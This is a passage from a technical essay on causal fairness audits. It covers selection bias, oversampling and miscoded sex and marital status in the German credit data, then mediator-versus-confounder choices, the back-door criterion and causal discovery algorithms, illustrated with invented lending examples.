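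With Y=1 for a good loan, an audit of these data estimates an effect on repayment, which is mostly evidence about borrowers' circumstances, as the previous section explained. The bank approved every loan in the file, but recent papers often obscure this. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the rows as people applying for loans, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls them 1,000 loan applicants. A reader who took Y=1 to mean "loan granted" would mistake the 70% share of good loans for an approval rate.

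The outcome coding also needs checking, because the 1994 file uses 1 for good and 2 for bad, while the corrected file uses 1 for good and 0 for bad. A program that treats the larger number as the favourable outcome gives the effect the right sign on the corrected file and the wrong sign on the 1994 file.

### Everyone in the file got a loan

A clerk had judged every borrower in the file creditworthy. According to Fabris and colleagues, Häußler considered a representative sample infeasible because the bank would have had to lend indiscriminately. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) call the general problem *selective labels*: we see whether people default only if a loan officer chose to lend to them.

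A made-up example shows how this can affect an audit. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a bank for a loan. Half of each sex are reliable, with a 10% chance of defaulting, and the other half have a 30% chance. The bank's clerks can tell the two types apart. They lend to every man, but only to reliable women.

| Applicants | Number | Get a loan | Default | Default rate among borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
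| Reliable men | 500 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Unreliable men | 500 | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Reliable women | 500 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Unreliable women | 500 | 0 | none | none |
| All men | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All women | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 10% |

If everyone had received a loan, 20% of each sex would have defaulted, so sex has no effect on repayment at this bank. Among actual borrowers, however, men default twice as often as women. With men as the advantaged group and repayment as the outcome, the observed gap is 80 − 90 = −10 points, so men appear to be at a disadvantage. Sex does affect the lending decision, with a total effect of 50 points in men's favour, but a file of borrowers doesn't include the 500 women whom the bank refused.

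The causal graph for this bank has three arrows:

sex → loan granted ← reliability → repayment

The loan decision is a collider, like loan approval in the savings example of the first section. A woman must be reliable to get a loan, but a man need not be, so sex is associated with repayment among borrowers even though no causal path leads from sex to repayment.

If the file recorded reliability, an auditor could compare reliable men with reliable women and find that both default at 10%. The German file records some of what the clerks knew, including the applicant's credit history and savings, but not the clerks' impressions of the person. Even a complete record would not be enough to measure a total effect. If lower pay made some women less reliable, reliability would be a mediator. Measuring the part of the effect that runs through it requires knowing how many of all the applicants were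 reliable, including those the bank turned away.

Selection can also hide an effect. In another version of the example, only 250 of the 1,000 women are reliable, because of lower pay, and 25% of all women would default if they all got loans. The clerks lend to the 250 reliable women and to 250 of the other 750. Half of the female borrowers are then reliable, as among the men, and both sexes default at 20%. The gap among borrowers is zero, but the total effect of sex on repayment is 5 percentage points.

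Fabris and colleagues note that the selection matters less if the bank wants a model for a second check, after a clerk has screened the applicants. An audit of such a model could treat the people who passed the screening as its population. This reasoning holds only if later clerks apply the same standards as those of the 1970s.

### Bad loans are too common

The 30% share of bad loans comes from the sampling. According to the 2019 entry, the sample has "bad credits heavily oversampled", which gives researchers enough of them to study. Oversampling inflates both default rates and the gaps between groups.

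Suppose a bank has made 10,000 loans, half to an advantaged group and half to a disadvantaged group, and that 4% of the loans to the advantaged group and 8% of those to the disadvantaged group go bad. That makes 600 bad loans and 9,400 good ones. To create a file like the German one, a researcher draws 300 of the bad loans and 700 of the good ones at random.

| | Bad loans, advantaged group | Bad loans, disadvantaged group | Gap in repayment |
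|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 loans | 4.0% | 8.0% | 4 points |
| Sample of 1,000 | 21.9% | 36.9% | 15 points |

The gap has grown from 4 points to 15, although no loan has been mislabelled. In both rows, the *odds* of a bad loan (the number of bad loans divided by the number of good ones) are 2.1 times as high in the disadvantaged group. Oversampling multiplies the odds in both groups by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For the same reason, it cannot create a gap between two groups that repay equally well. An auditor who knows the bank's real default rate can weight the loans during estimation to undo the distortion.

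But oversampling enlarges gaps that selection has created. At the bank that refused unreliable women, oversampling bad loans until they made up 30% of the sample would raise the default rate to about 35% for men and 19% for women. The gap would grow from 10 points to nearly 16, even though none of it came from an effect of sex on repayment.

The sample's high rate of bad borrowers is also a problem for studies that use the file to imitate a lender. The cost table in the 1994 entry makes accepting a bad borrower five times as costly as rejecting a good one, so a lender using it should accept anyone whose chance of being bad is below one in six, or 16.7%. In the example above, the average borrower in either group is well below that limit in reality but well above it in the sample. A simulated lender that used the sample's rates would therefore be far too strict, and its approval gap would not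 resemble a real bank's.

### One code for single men and married women

The file records sex only in a column that combines it with marital status, and researchers have relied on the 1994 code table to separate the two. In *South German Credit Data* (2019), Ulrike Grömping showed that the table is wrong. The corrected edition draws on a version that the University of Munich published in 2010 and on several other German-language sources. The last column gives the shares that Fabris and colleagues report for the corrected data.

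| Code | 1994 table | Corrected table | Share of borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male: divorced or separated | Male: divorced or separated | 5.0% |
| 2 | Female: divorced, separated or married | Female: not single; or male: single | 31.0% |
| 3 | Male: single | Male: married or widowed | 54.8% |
| 4 | Male: married or widowed | Female: single | 9.2% |
| 5 | Female: single | (no such code) | none |

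Under the 1994 table, code 2 contains all the women in the data, so the file seems to have 310 women and 690 men. Under the corrected table, code 2 covers both non-single women and single men, and the file doesn't show which of the 310 are women. Only the 92 borrowers with code 4 are certainly women, and researchers who use the 1994 table count them all as men. The corrected table also lacks a category for widows, so their code is uncertain.

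How much this distorts a comparison depends on how many of the 310 people labelled female are women. Of the 690 people labelled male, 92 (13%) are women. If women and men repay at different rates and marital status makes no difference, the measured gap is 87% of the true gap when all 310 are women and 37% when half are. The measured gap has the wrong sign when fewer than 42 are women.

Dropping code 2 would keep only the borrowers whose sex is certain. The remaining 598 men are all married, widowed, divorced or separated, and the remaining 92 women are all single. Every difference in sex is then also a difference in marital status, so no method could separate the effect of sex from that of marital status.

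The mistake can also affect calculations unrelated to prediction. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) sensibly examines how people came to be in the data, but it uses the 31% figure for women and the German population of 1994, the year the file reached the archive. Its formula, which amounts to a woman's chance of being in the data divided by a man's, gives 0.42. Under the corrected codes, the share of women is between 9% and 40%, and the formula gives between 0.10 and 0.63. Women are probably under-represented whatever the true figure, but we cannot tell whether fewer of them applied or the clerks refused more of them.

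### Other codes with the wrong meaning

Fabris and colleagues report that Grömping lists errors in the documentation of eight variables. The table shows four fields with the code numbers used in the 1994 file. DM stands for Deutsche Mark.

| Field | Code | 1994 table | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 1 | Below 0 DM | No checking account |
| | 2 | 0 to under 200 DM | Below 0 DM |
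| | 3 | 200 DM or more, or regular salary | 0 to under 200 DM |
| | 4 | No checking account | 200 DM or more |
| Credit history | 0 | No loans taken, or all duly repaid | Late payments in the past |
| | 1 | All loans at this bank duly repaid | Critical account, or loans elsewhere |
| | 2 | Existing loans duly repaid so far | No loans taken, or all duly repaid |
| | 3 | Late payments in the past | Existing loans duly repaid so far |
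| | 4 | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | All loans at this bank duly repaid |
| Housing | 1 | Rents | Lives rent-free |
| | 2 | Owns | Rents |
| | 3 | Lives rent-free | Owns |
| Foreign worker | 1 | Yes | No |
| | 2 | No | Yes |

The reversed code for foreign workers should have been the easiest error to notice, because under the 1994 table more than 95% of a German bank's customers were foreign workers. With the meanings corrected, fewer than 50 of the 1,000 were. The corrected file also swaps the code numbers, so that 1 now means a foreign worker, and anyone who combines the two editions has to allow for this. An auditor can catch such errors by counting the people under each code and checking whether the counts are plausible.

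Fabris and colleagues point out that such errors do not change a prediction method's numerical results, because a program gives the same answer whatever the codes mean. They advise against using the 1994 edition to explain predictions, because the explanations come out strange. For example, a model could seem to favor customers with a critical account when it actually favors those who have repaid everything.

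The same warning applies to causal audits, which have to decide which variables affect which. An auditor who thinks that older people repay better because they own their homes would find that housing code 2, the largest group, means renters. The instalment rate is also easy to misread. Its codes run from 1, for 35% or more of disposable income, to 4, for less than 20%, so a higher code means a lighter burden.

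The loan amounts in the corrected edition are still the result of an unknown transformation that preserves their order, so an auditor can rank the loans by size but cannot add them up or calculate a profit in marks. The file has no empty cells, but "no property" shares a code with "unknown", and so does "no savings account", so an auditor cannot tell borrowers who had no property or savings account from those whose information was missing.

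### Studies of 2025 and 2026 that still use sex

The correction has been public since November 2019. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless lists sex as a sensitive attribute of the German data, as do many papers from the past two years. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) derives a binary gender from the combined column, following *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). One of its analyses assumes that women gain more than men from a loan they repay, so it assigns the larger benefit to a group that must be partly misclassified. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) also uses gender, and leaves the combined column out of its list of financial features on the ground that it encodes gender.

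*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (November 2026) compares a privileged group called "Male Single" with everyone else. That label must come from the 1994 table, because no corrected code covers single men alone. The group consists of the married and widowed men of code 3, and any single men in the data belong to the group the study calls unprivileged.

Ready-made versions of the file help the error persist. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses an edition with nine attributes, one of which is "Sex". The study justifies its choice of attribute by European and German anti-discrimination law. That is a good reason to study sex, but it does not make the column accurate. The fairml package for the statistical language R also has a gender column, according to R Documentation's *German Credit Data*. Users of these versions never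 see the combined column, so they have little reason to look for a problem. Other editions are sound, such as the one in the rchallenge package, which includes Grömping's corrections according to R Documentation's *German Credit Data*.

These studies may still be useful as tests of software, since an algorithm that equalises results between two groups can be tested on any two groups. But we can learn nothing about women and men from their findings. Fabris and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that experiments with a sex variable from this file are "noisy at best", but they still advise fairness researchers not to use the variable at all.

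### What age still allows

The file gives age in years, and the 2019 correction reports no errors in the ages. *findr* (2026), a study of credit-scoring models, uses the corrected edition with age as the sensitive attribute. It compares borrowers aged 25 or under, who are 19% of the file, with older borrowers.

An auditor can ask whether age affected repayment among people this bank lent to in the mid-1970s. Odds ratios are the safest way to express the answer, for the reason given above, and calculating gaps in percentage points requires the bank's real default rate. The auditor can also ask how a scoring model trained on these records treats younger and older people. The outcome is then the model's score, which the auditor can calculate for everyone in the file, though the model will have learned only from people the clerks accepted.

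The data cannot show whether the bank turned young applicants away, which also makes it harder to measure how age affects repayment. If the clerks were stricter with applicants under 25, the young borrowers in the file were better risks than young applicants in general, and the data understate any harm that youth did to repayment. An audit of age therefore has to assume something about how the clerks chose borrowers, as an audit of sex would, but it has the advantage of knowing which group each borrower belongs to.

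Authors also divide age differently, and the division changes the question:

- *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) treats people older than 25 as the privileged group, a rule that it takes from a paper of 2009.
- *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses four bands, with limits at 30, 40 and 50.
- *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* compares people between 25 and 60 with everyone outside that range.

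The last choice puts 20-year-olds and pensioners in one group. If youth lowers repayment and old age raises it, the two effects partly cancel, and the result describes neither. The file has little data on pensioners in any case, since only about 50 of the 1,000 borrowers were 60 or over and half were 33 or younger.

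## Drawing the graph: how one arrow changes the answer

An auditor of the German credit data can learn from the correct code table what each column means, but not which columns influence which. Working that out requires outside knowledge of why people live, work and borrow as they do. The auditor records this knowledge in a causal graph, and two graphs that differ by a single arrow can give effects of opposite sign from the same records.

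### Writing down a graph

In the procedure Plečko and Bareinboim describe, the auditor takes each variable in turn, asks which recorded variables its value might depend on, and draws an arrow to it from each of them. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that may share an unrecorded cause. An arrow doesn't specify the form or size of the influence. In the Berkeley example, arrows from gender and department to admission also fit a university where being a man helps only applicants to the sciences.

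The order of events rules out many arrows, because nothing influences what came before it. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, sort the variables of the COMPAS data into three tiers, with race, sex and age first, previous offences next and reoffending last. They allow arrows only within a tier or towards a later one. The tiers should reflect the order in which things happened, which may differ from the order in which they were recorded. For example, a form may ask for an applicant's income before their schooling, but the schooling usually came first.

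Some variables belong in the graph even though the data file has no column for them. Parents' wealth belongs there if it could influence two recorded variables. So does a variable for whether a person appears in the file, with arrows from whatever affected who applied and who got a loan.

The number of decisions grows quickly with the number of variables. The German file has 21 columns and therefore 210 pairs of variables, and the auditor has to decide whether each pair needs an arrow. Sorting the variables into the groups of the standard fairness model removes most of these decisions, but the auditor still has to decide whether the sensitive attribute influences each of the other variables.

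### One table under two graphs

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 600 from the advantaged group (group 1) and 400 from the disadvantaged group (group 0). The file shows whether each applicant lives in a prosperous district.

| Group | District | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Prosperous | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Group 1 | Elsewhere | 200 | 120 | 60% |
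| Group 1 | Both | 600 | 460 | 76.7% |
| Group 0 | Prosperous | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Group 0 | Elsewhere | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| Group 0 | Both | 400 | 285 | 71.3% |

The observed gap is 76.7 − 71.3 = +5.4 points in favor of group 1, but within each district group 1 does worse by 5 points. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because two-thirds of group 1 but only a quarter of group 0 live where the lender's approval rate is higher.

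We assume for now that group and district may both influence approval, and that no unrecorded variable matters. The only open question is how to draw the arrow between group and district.

Suppose that group membership influences where people live, perhaps because landlords steer tenants by group. The district is then a mediator:

group → district → approval, and group → approval

Nothing influences group membership, so setting it gives the same approval rates as observing it. If all 1,000 applicants belonged to group 1, two-thirds would live in the prosperous district and the lender would approve about 767 of them. If they all belonged to group 0, a quarter would live there and the lender would approve about 713. The total effect is therefore +5.4 points, the same as the observed gap.

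To split it, take the approval rates of group 1 and the addresses of group 0. This gives 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 60% = 66.25%, and the unrounded rates for the two groups are 76.67% and 71.25%. Then

direct effect = 66.25 − 71.25 = −5.0 points

indirect effect = 76.67 − 66.25 = +10.4 points

On this reading the lender puts group 1 at a disadvantage of 5 points, but group 1's advantage in housing outweighs it.

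Now reverse the arrow. Suppose that the groups are speakers of two languages, that people stay in the district where they grew up, and that the district influences which language they speak. The district is then a confounder:

district → group → approval, and district → approval

Changing an applicant's language doesn't change where they live, so half of the 1,000 applicants are in the prosperous district whichever group everyone is in. With everyone in group 1, the lender approves 85% of 500 and 60% of 500, or 725 loans. With everyone in group 0, it approves 90% of 500 and 65% of 500, or 775. The total effect is −5.0 points, all of it direct, and the spurious part is 5.4 − (−5.0) = +10.4 points.

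Depending on one arrow, the same records imply about 54 more loans if everyone belonged to group 1 instead of group 0, or 50 fewer. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains why the second answer has to be negative. An action that raises the chance of an event in every subpopulation also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change their relative sizes. If the district is a confounder, changing people's group leaves their districts unchanged, so an effect that is negative in both districts must be negative overall. If the district is a mediator, changing people's group also moves some of them to another district, so the rule does not apply.

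More records would not help us choose between the graphs, since both can produce any table of this kind. A hidden common cause of group and approval would make both figures wrong.

### The back-door criterion

The rule that gives the right treatment of the district in each case comes from Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. A *path* is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z meets the *back-door criterion* for the attribute A and the outcome Y if

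1. A influences none of the variables in Z, directly or through others;
2. Z blocks every path between A and Y that has an arrow pointing into A.

Such a path enters the attribute "through the back door" and can create an association between A and Y that A did not cause. Holding a variable on the path constant blocks the path if that variable is a common cause or an intermediate step. A collider already blocks the path, and holding constant the collider or anything it influences removes that block.

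If Z meets the criterion, the total effect is identified, and *back-door adjustment* computes it:

P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ P(Y=1 | A=a, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

where the sum runs over all values z. The weight P(Z=z) is the share of the whole population with that value. Putting the group's own share there instead would just give back the group's observed rate. With the district as confounder, the formula is the calculation above, with weights of one half each.

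If the district is a mediator, no arrow points into the group, so there is no back-door path to block and the right set Z is empty. Adjusting for the district would also break the first condition. It would give −5.0 points when the total effect is +5.4, because the formula changes everyone's group but keeps their address, although by assumption many of them would have had a different address in a different group.

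This error is common in medical research. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* notes that researchers often confuse mediators with confounders and usually adjust for any variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome. In the lender's table, the district is associated with both under either graph, so a researcher with this habit would adjust for it in both cases. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, recommends choosing the variables based on causal assumptions instead of the data alone.

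At this lender, the direct effect is −5.0 under either graph only because group 1 trails by the same 5 points in each district. Binkytė and colleagues give one formula for the direct effect, weighted by the whole population, whether the third variable is a mediator or a confounder. For a mediator, however, the natural direct effect must be weighted by group 0's distribution. If group 1 trailed by 5 points in the prosperous district and by 15 elsewhere, population weights would give −10 points, but group 0's weights, a quarter and three-quarters, would give −12.5.

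### A graph in which the lender favours group 1

The second condition also excludes some variables that the attribute does not influence. The same table could arise from different causes, with the region a family comes from influencing both a person's group and the district they live in. Having a steady job makes it easier to live in the prosperous district, and 60% of applicants in each group have one. The file records neither region nor job status. The lender ignores addresses. It approves everyone with a steady job, and among the rest it approves 100 of 240 in group 1 but only 45 of 160 in group 0.

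These rules produce 460 and 285 approvals, as in the table. They also reproduce the figures for each district if the following shares of applicants have steady jobs:

| District | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | 74% | 86% |
| Elsewhere | 31% | 51% |

This lender favours group 1. The total effect is +5.4 points, and all of it is direct. The only back-door path is

group ← region → district ← steady job → approval

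and the district is a collider on it, so the path is blocked as long as the auditor leaves the district alone. Adjusting for the district would give −5.0 points and make the lender appear to favour group 0. Within the prosperous district, members of group 0 are more likely to have steady jobs, because fewer of them came from families in the right region and a job was their main way in.

Pearl uses this structure to show that knowing the order of events is not enough to decide whether to adjust for a variable. The district could come before or after the attribute in time, and adjusting for it would be wrong in both cases. If this lender also used the address, neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted figure would be right, because the path from region through district to approval would be open without adjustment, and adjusting would open the path through the steady job. The standard fairness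 model avoids the problem by assuming that no hidden common cause links the confounders and the outcome.

Adjusting for more variables is therefore not necessarily safer. Pearl constructs a graph with five additional variables in which adjusting for them one after another can reverse the association each time, so the estimate alternates between correct and incorrect. An auditor who adds columns until the result looks stable may have just stopped at a convenient point.

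### When each variable took its value

In the lender's table, "district" could mean the place where someone was born or the place where they live now. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* discusses the same ambiguity for socioeconomic position. Socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, because history shaped both a family's race and its position, whereas position in adulthood is more likely to be a result of race. An auditor who has both measurements can adjust for the early one and leave the later one unadjusted. If only one is available, whether to treat it as a confounder or a result of race depends on when it was measured.

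Rajamanickam's study of New York mortgages shows how hard this can be in practice. Its graph places census tract characteristics, loan type and lender type before race, and the applicant's finances after it. In US mortgage records, however, the tract is that of the home the applicant wants to buy, a choice made in adulthood. Race may well affect that choice, as well as which lender a person goes to. Treating these variables as mediators would move whatever part of the gap they carry from the spurious part to the total effect.

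Researchers disagree even about the Berkeley admissions, where women applied to departments that admitted fewer people. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) describe this pattern as confounding in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, while Plečko and Bareinboim treat the department as a mediator. In Plečko and Bareinboim's model of a university that ignores gender, adjusting for the department gives the correct direct effect of zero, but the total effect is 14 points.

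In the COMPAS data, the direction of the arrows linking race to age and sex is in doubt. Binkytė and colleagues estimated the total effect of race on reoffending under graphs produced by several learning algorithms. The estimate was 12.5 percentage points when age and sex were treated as effects of race and 5.0 points when they were treated as confounders. Race does not affect a person's age, and the COMPAS graph of Plečko and Bareinboim, described earlier, treats both age and gender as confounders. The 5.0-point estimate is therefore easier to defend, at least for these two variables.

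### What could cause a person's sex, age or race

If nothing influences the attribute and it shares no hidden common cause with the outcome, there are no back-door paths. In an unselected sample, the total effect then equals the observed gap, and the auditor doesn't need to adjust for anything.

Sex comes closest to meeting this condition, because chance largely determines it at conception. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* compares a country's whole population to a large randomised trial in which birth assigns the sex. Schooling, occupation, marital status, income and housing follow birth, so they are possible mediators. Pearl treats sex in this way in *Lord’s Paradox Revisited*, which analyses a puzzle about how a university diet affects the weight of men and women. He treats a student's initial weight as a mediator of the effect of sex and assumes no confounding,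 so the data identify both the total and the direct effect. He suggests that readers who dislike calling gender a cause think of hormones instead.

The comparison with a trial is only approximate. Where parents use sex-selective abortion, for example, their wealth and the number of children they already have can influence a child's sex.

Selection is a bigger problem, because hardly any audit covers a whole population. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* uses data on law students, which include only people who went to college and took the entrance test. If the men in such data had been born female in the 1950s, most would not have gone to college, so the women who did apply are a poor guide to what those men would have been like as women. The paper shows that selection does no harm exactly when sex changes the chance of entering the data by the same proportion for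 every kind of person. If women are half as likely to enter as men, every kind of man must have been half as likely to enter had he been born female. This condition would fail if discouragement kept out women with average grades more than women with excellent ones.

Suppose, as in the paper's example, that a severe disability halves the hours a person can study. Those who still finish college and apply to law school are exceptional candidates, and without the disability they would probably have done better than the average applicant. A model that assumes no selection would predict that they would have been average. It would underestimate the effect of the disability, because the people it affected most are missing from the data.

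Age arguably has no causes either, since only time makes anyone older. But other variables can affect which people of each age are in a file. Poorer people die earlier, so the 75-year-olds in a sample come from better-off backgrounds than the 40-year-olds. Migration can have a similar effect. West Germany recruited foreign workers, mostly young adults, until late 1973, so a bank's foreign customers there were probably younger than its other customers, although neither age nor foreign-worker status caused the other. A graph of such records needs a two-headed arrow between the two variables. If foreign-worker status affects repayment, the effect of age will differ from the observed gap in repayment between age groups.

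The case for treating the attribute as unconfounded is weakest for race. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes Kaufman and Cooper, who argue that a person's race is fixed before anyone measures their social position, so social position is always a result of race. This is true of a person's own income and schooling, but not of the parental wealth and address they inherit along with their race. Immigration also gives racial groups different age structures. The standard fairness model allows for such associations between the attribute and the confounders.

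Much of the research on counterfactual fairness instead requires the set of sensitive attributes to be *ancestrally closed*, which means that no variable outside the set causes an attribute or shares a hidden cause with it. Otherwise a lender could treat people differently according to their mother's race and still pass a test that covers only their own race. An auditor who follows this rule adds the parents' race to the attribute, so the effects of the parents' race on the family's wealth count towards the total effect. If the attribute is only the applicant's own race, those effects belong to the spurious part.

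Allowing for an association between the attribute and a background variable does little harm when the variable was settled before birth. If parents' wealth turns out to have no association with the attribute, adjusting for it leaves the total effect unchanged, provided no hidden cause makes it a collider. Adjusting does serious harm when the attribute may have influenced the variable, such as adult social position in a study of race, because it removes part of the total effect. What remains can still overstate the direct effect, because one or two columns of data rarely capture the whole of a person's social position.

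### The assumptions to defend

The table lists the assumptions that the total effect for the invented lender depends on, using the graph in which the district is a confounder.

| Assumption | Meaning at the lender | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each arrow points the right way | The district influences group membership, not the reverse | Landlords steer tenants by group |
| Each missing arrow is rightly missing | No unrecorded variable influences both group and approval | Parents' wealth influences both |
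| No interference between people | One applicant's group does not affect another's decision | The bank has money for a fixed number of loans |
| Overlap | Both groups live in both districts | Nobody in group 0 lives in the prosperous district |
| A well-defined attribute | "Group" means the language a person speaks | The column mixes language, religion and citizenship |

Some of the missing arrows concern whether a person appears in the file. Appearing in the file can be a collider, as it was at the bank that refused unreliable women, where sex and reliability both affected who was in the file.

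Interference is easy to overlook in lending. If this lender had money for only the 745 applications it approved, it would approve 745 whether everyone belonged to group 1 or everyone belonged to group 0. The total effect as defined would be zero, even if the lender ranked every member of one group above every member of the other. An auditor of such a lender would have to estimate something else, such as how one applicant's chances would change if only that applicant's group changed. Joint applications by couples and property valuations that depend on the neighbours raise similar problems.

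Overlap matters because back-door adjustment needs an approval rate for each group at every level of the confounders. Suppose all 400 members of group 0 lived outside the prosperous district, with an approval rate of 65%, and everything else stayed the same. Then 40% of applicants would live in the prosperous district, but none of them would belong to group 0. Group 0's approval rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the total effect could be anything from −9 to +31 points. A regression program would still give a single number by extending the pattern from the other district. The German credit file has the same defect when an auditor keeps only the borrowers whose sex is certain, as the previous section explained.

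One practical test of what a change of sex or race would mean is to describe the experiment the audit is meant to imitate. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that various authors recommend this for observational studies generally. An auditor who accepts race itself as a cause, without any such experiment, still has to state which features of a person's life would differ along with their race.

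Of these assumptions, an auditor can check only overlap directly in the records. The data can sometimes rule out a graph that omits an arrow. For example, if group and district had no connection of any kind, the same share of each group would live in the prosperous district, whereas the actual shares are 67% and 25%. But the data cannot show which way the arrow between them should point.

### Who draws the graph

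Plečko and Bareinboim argue that causal models need input from domain experts, social scientists and policy-makers. Cohausz et al. (2025), in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, say that building such graphs is error-prone and that stakeholders should take part. They also found that algorithms learn more accurate graphs when they start from background knowledge. For a lending audit, this suggests consulting a loan officer, who knows what the staff look at, someone who has studied housing and work in the area, and members of the groups concerned, who may know of obstacles that never appear in a file. A statistician can turn their answers into arrows but has no special knowledge of whether landlords steer tenants.

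In practice the group is often much smaller. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026), an audit of heart-failure patients' records, relied on a single domain expert and the published literature for its reference graph. The study's measure of the spurious part was positive under that graph but strongly negative under one an algorithm had learned from the data. The expert also drew the graph after the data had been collected, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness. Someone who has already seen that two variables are correlated may find it hard to leave out the arrow between them.

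One precaution is to have each participant draw a graph separately, before anyone looks at the outcomes, and to keep the dated drafts. The lender should contribute what it knows about its own procedures but should not decide disputed arrows. A lender accused of favouring group 1 would prefer the graph that gives −5.0, and a plaintiff would prefer the one that gives +5.4.

Comparing the drafts shows where people disagree. The audit can then record each position, the reason for it, its consequences and the evidence that might settle the matter. For the invented lender, the record could look like this:

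| Position on the district | Reason | Total effect | Direct effect | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership influences it | Landlords steer tenants | +5.4 | −5.0 | Matched enquiries to landlords from both groups |
| It influences group membership | Children pick up the local language | −5.0 | −5.0 | Parents' language and the applicant's first address |
| It has no influence, but reflects having a steady job | Loan officers never look at the address | +5.4 | +5.4 | The lender's written rules and applicants' job records |

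The direct effect needs its own column. People who believe landlords steer tenants and people who believe the district only reflects employment agree on a total effect of +5.4, but draw opposite conclusions about the lender's conduct.

Some disputed arrows, such as an arrow between two mediators, make no difference to the total effect, and the auditor can check this by applying the back-door criterion to each version of the graph. If the dispute does change the result and no evidence is available to settle it, the audit has to report the figure for each graph. An average of +5.4 and −5.0 would be close to zero, which is not the effect under either graph.

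## Learning the graph from data, and reporting a range

When people disagree about an arrow in the graph, an auditor can use *causal discovery* algorithms, which build a graph from the records, sometimes with a few restrictions from the user. Under strong assumptions, these algorithms can identify which variables are directly connected, but they usually leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. The auditor should then compute the effect under every graph that is still possible and report the range of estimates.

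### Three graphs that fit the same records

Suppose a lender decides by district alone. It approves 90% of applicants from a prosperous district and 60% of the rest. In group 1, 70% of applicants live in the prosperous district, compared with 30% in group 0, so the approval rates are 81% and 69%. The observed gap is 12 points, although the two groups have the same approval rate within each district.

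| Graph | Approval rates of the two groups | Total effect of group |
|---|---|---|
| group → district → approval | Differ overall, equal within each district | 12 points |
| group ← district → approval | Differ overall, equal within each district | 0 |
| group ← district ← approval | Differ overall, equal within each district | 0 |
| group → district ← approval | Equal overall, differ within districts | 0 |

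The records rule out the fourth graph but cannot separate the other three. With G for group, D for district and Y for approval, the three graphs generate the records as follows:

P(G) × P(D | G) × P(Y | D) = P(D) × P(G | D) × P(Y | D) = P(Y) × P(D | Y) × P(G | D)

The products are equal by the definition of conditional probability, so more applications would not help tell the graphs apart. Theorists call such graphs *Markov equivalent*. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) introduce the idea with the same pattern in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, and draw the whole class as a single graph, with plain lines where the direction is undetermined: group — district — approval.

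Time order rules out the third graph, because the lender made its decisions after people had settled in their districts. The remaining two graphs give answers of 12 points and zero. The lender's table in the previous section was even less informative. Its approval rates differed by group within each district as well as overall, so no two variables were independent and all six orderings of the three variables fit. Putting approval last leaves the two graphs that gave +5.4 and −5.0.

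### What the algorithms recover

PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses tests of independence. *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) describes its two stages. PC first draws a line between every pair of variables and deletes the line if the two are independent, either overall or among people with the same values of some other variables. It then looks for colliders. If two unconnected variables both connect to a third, and the test that found them independent did not hold the third constant, both arrows must point into the third. In the same stage, PC directs any line that would create a new collider if it pointed the other way. FCI (Fast Causal Inference) extends PC to data with hidden common causes. Its graphs can contain two-headed arrows, and they mark the arrow ends that the data do not determine.

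GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) searches for the graph with the highest score, where the score rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Equivalent graphs fit equally well with the same number of parameters, so they get the same score. GES therefore also returns a class of equivalent graphs, with the direction of some edges left undecided.

LiNGAM can go further because it makes stronger assumptions, namely that every variable is a linear function of its causes plus random noise, and that the noise does not follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Suppose a score equals an applicant's income, measured from 0 to 1, plus noise that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The scores then have the same spread at every income. But the spread of incomes varies with the score, because someone with a score near 2 must have an income near 1, while someone with a score of 1 could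 have any income. This asymmetry reveals which variable is the cause. With normal noise, the spread is constant in both directions, so it no longer shows which variable is the cause.

Binkytė and colleagues tested all four on 100,000 simulated records of six variables joined by seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES each oriented four arrows correctly and left the direction of the other three undetermined, which more records would not have changed. LiNGAM recovered the whole graph when the noise was uniform but got it wrong when the noise was normal. The team could not use LiNGAM on the COMPAS or Adult data because they mix categories with numbers, as most lending records do.

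### Assumptions that audits tend to break

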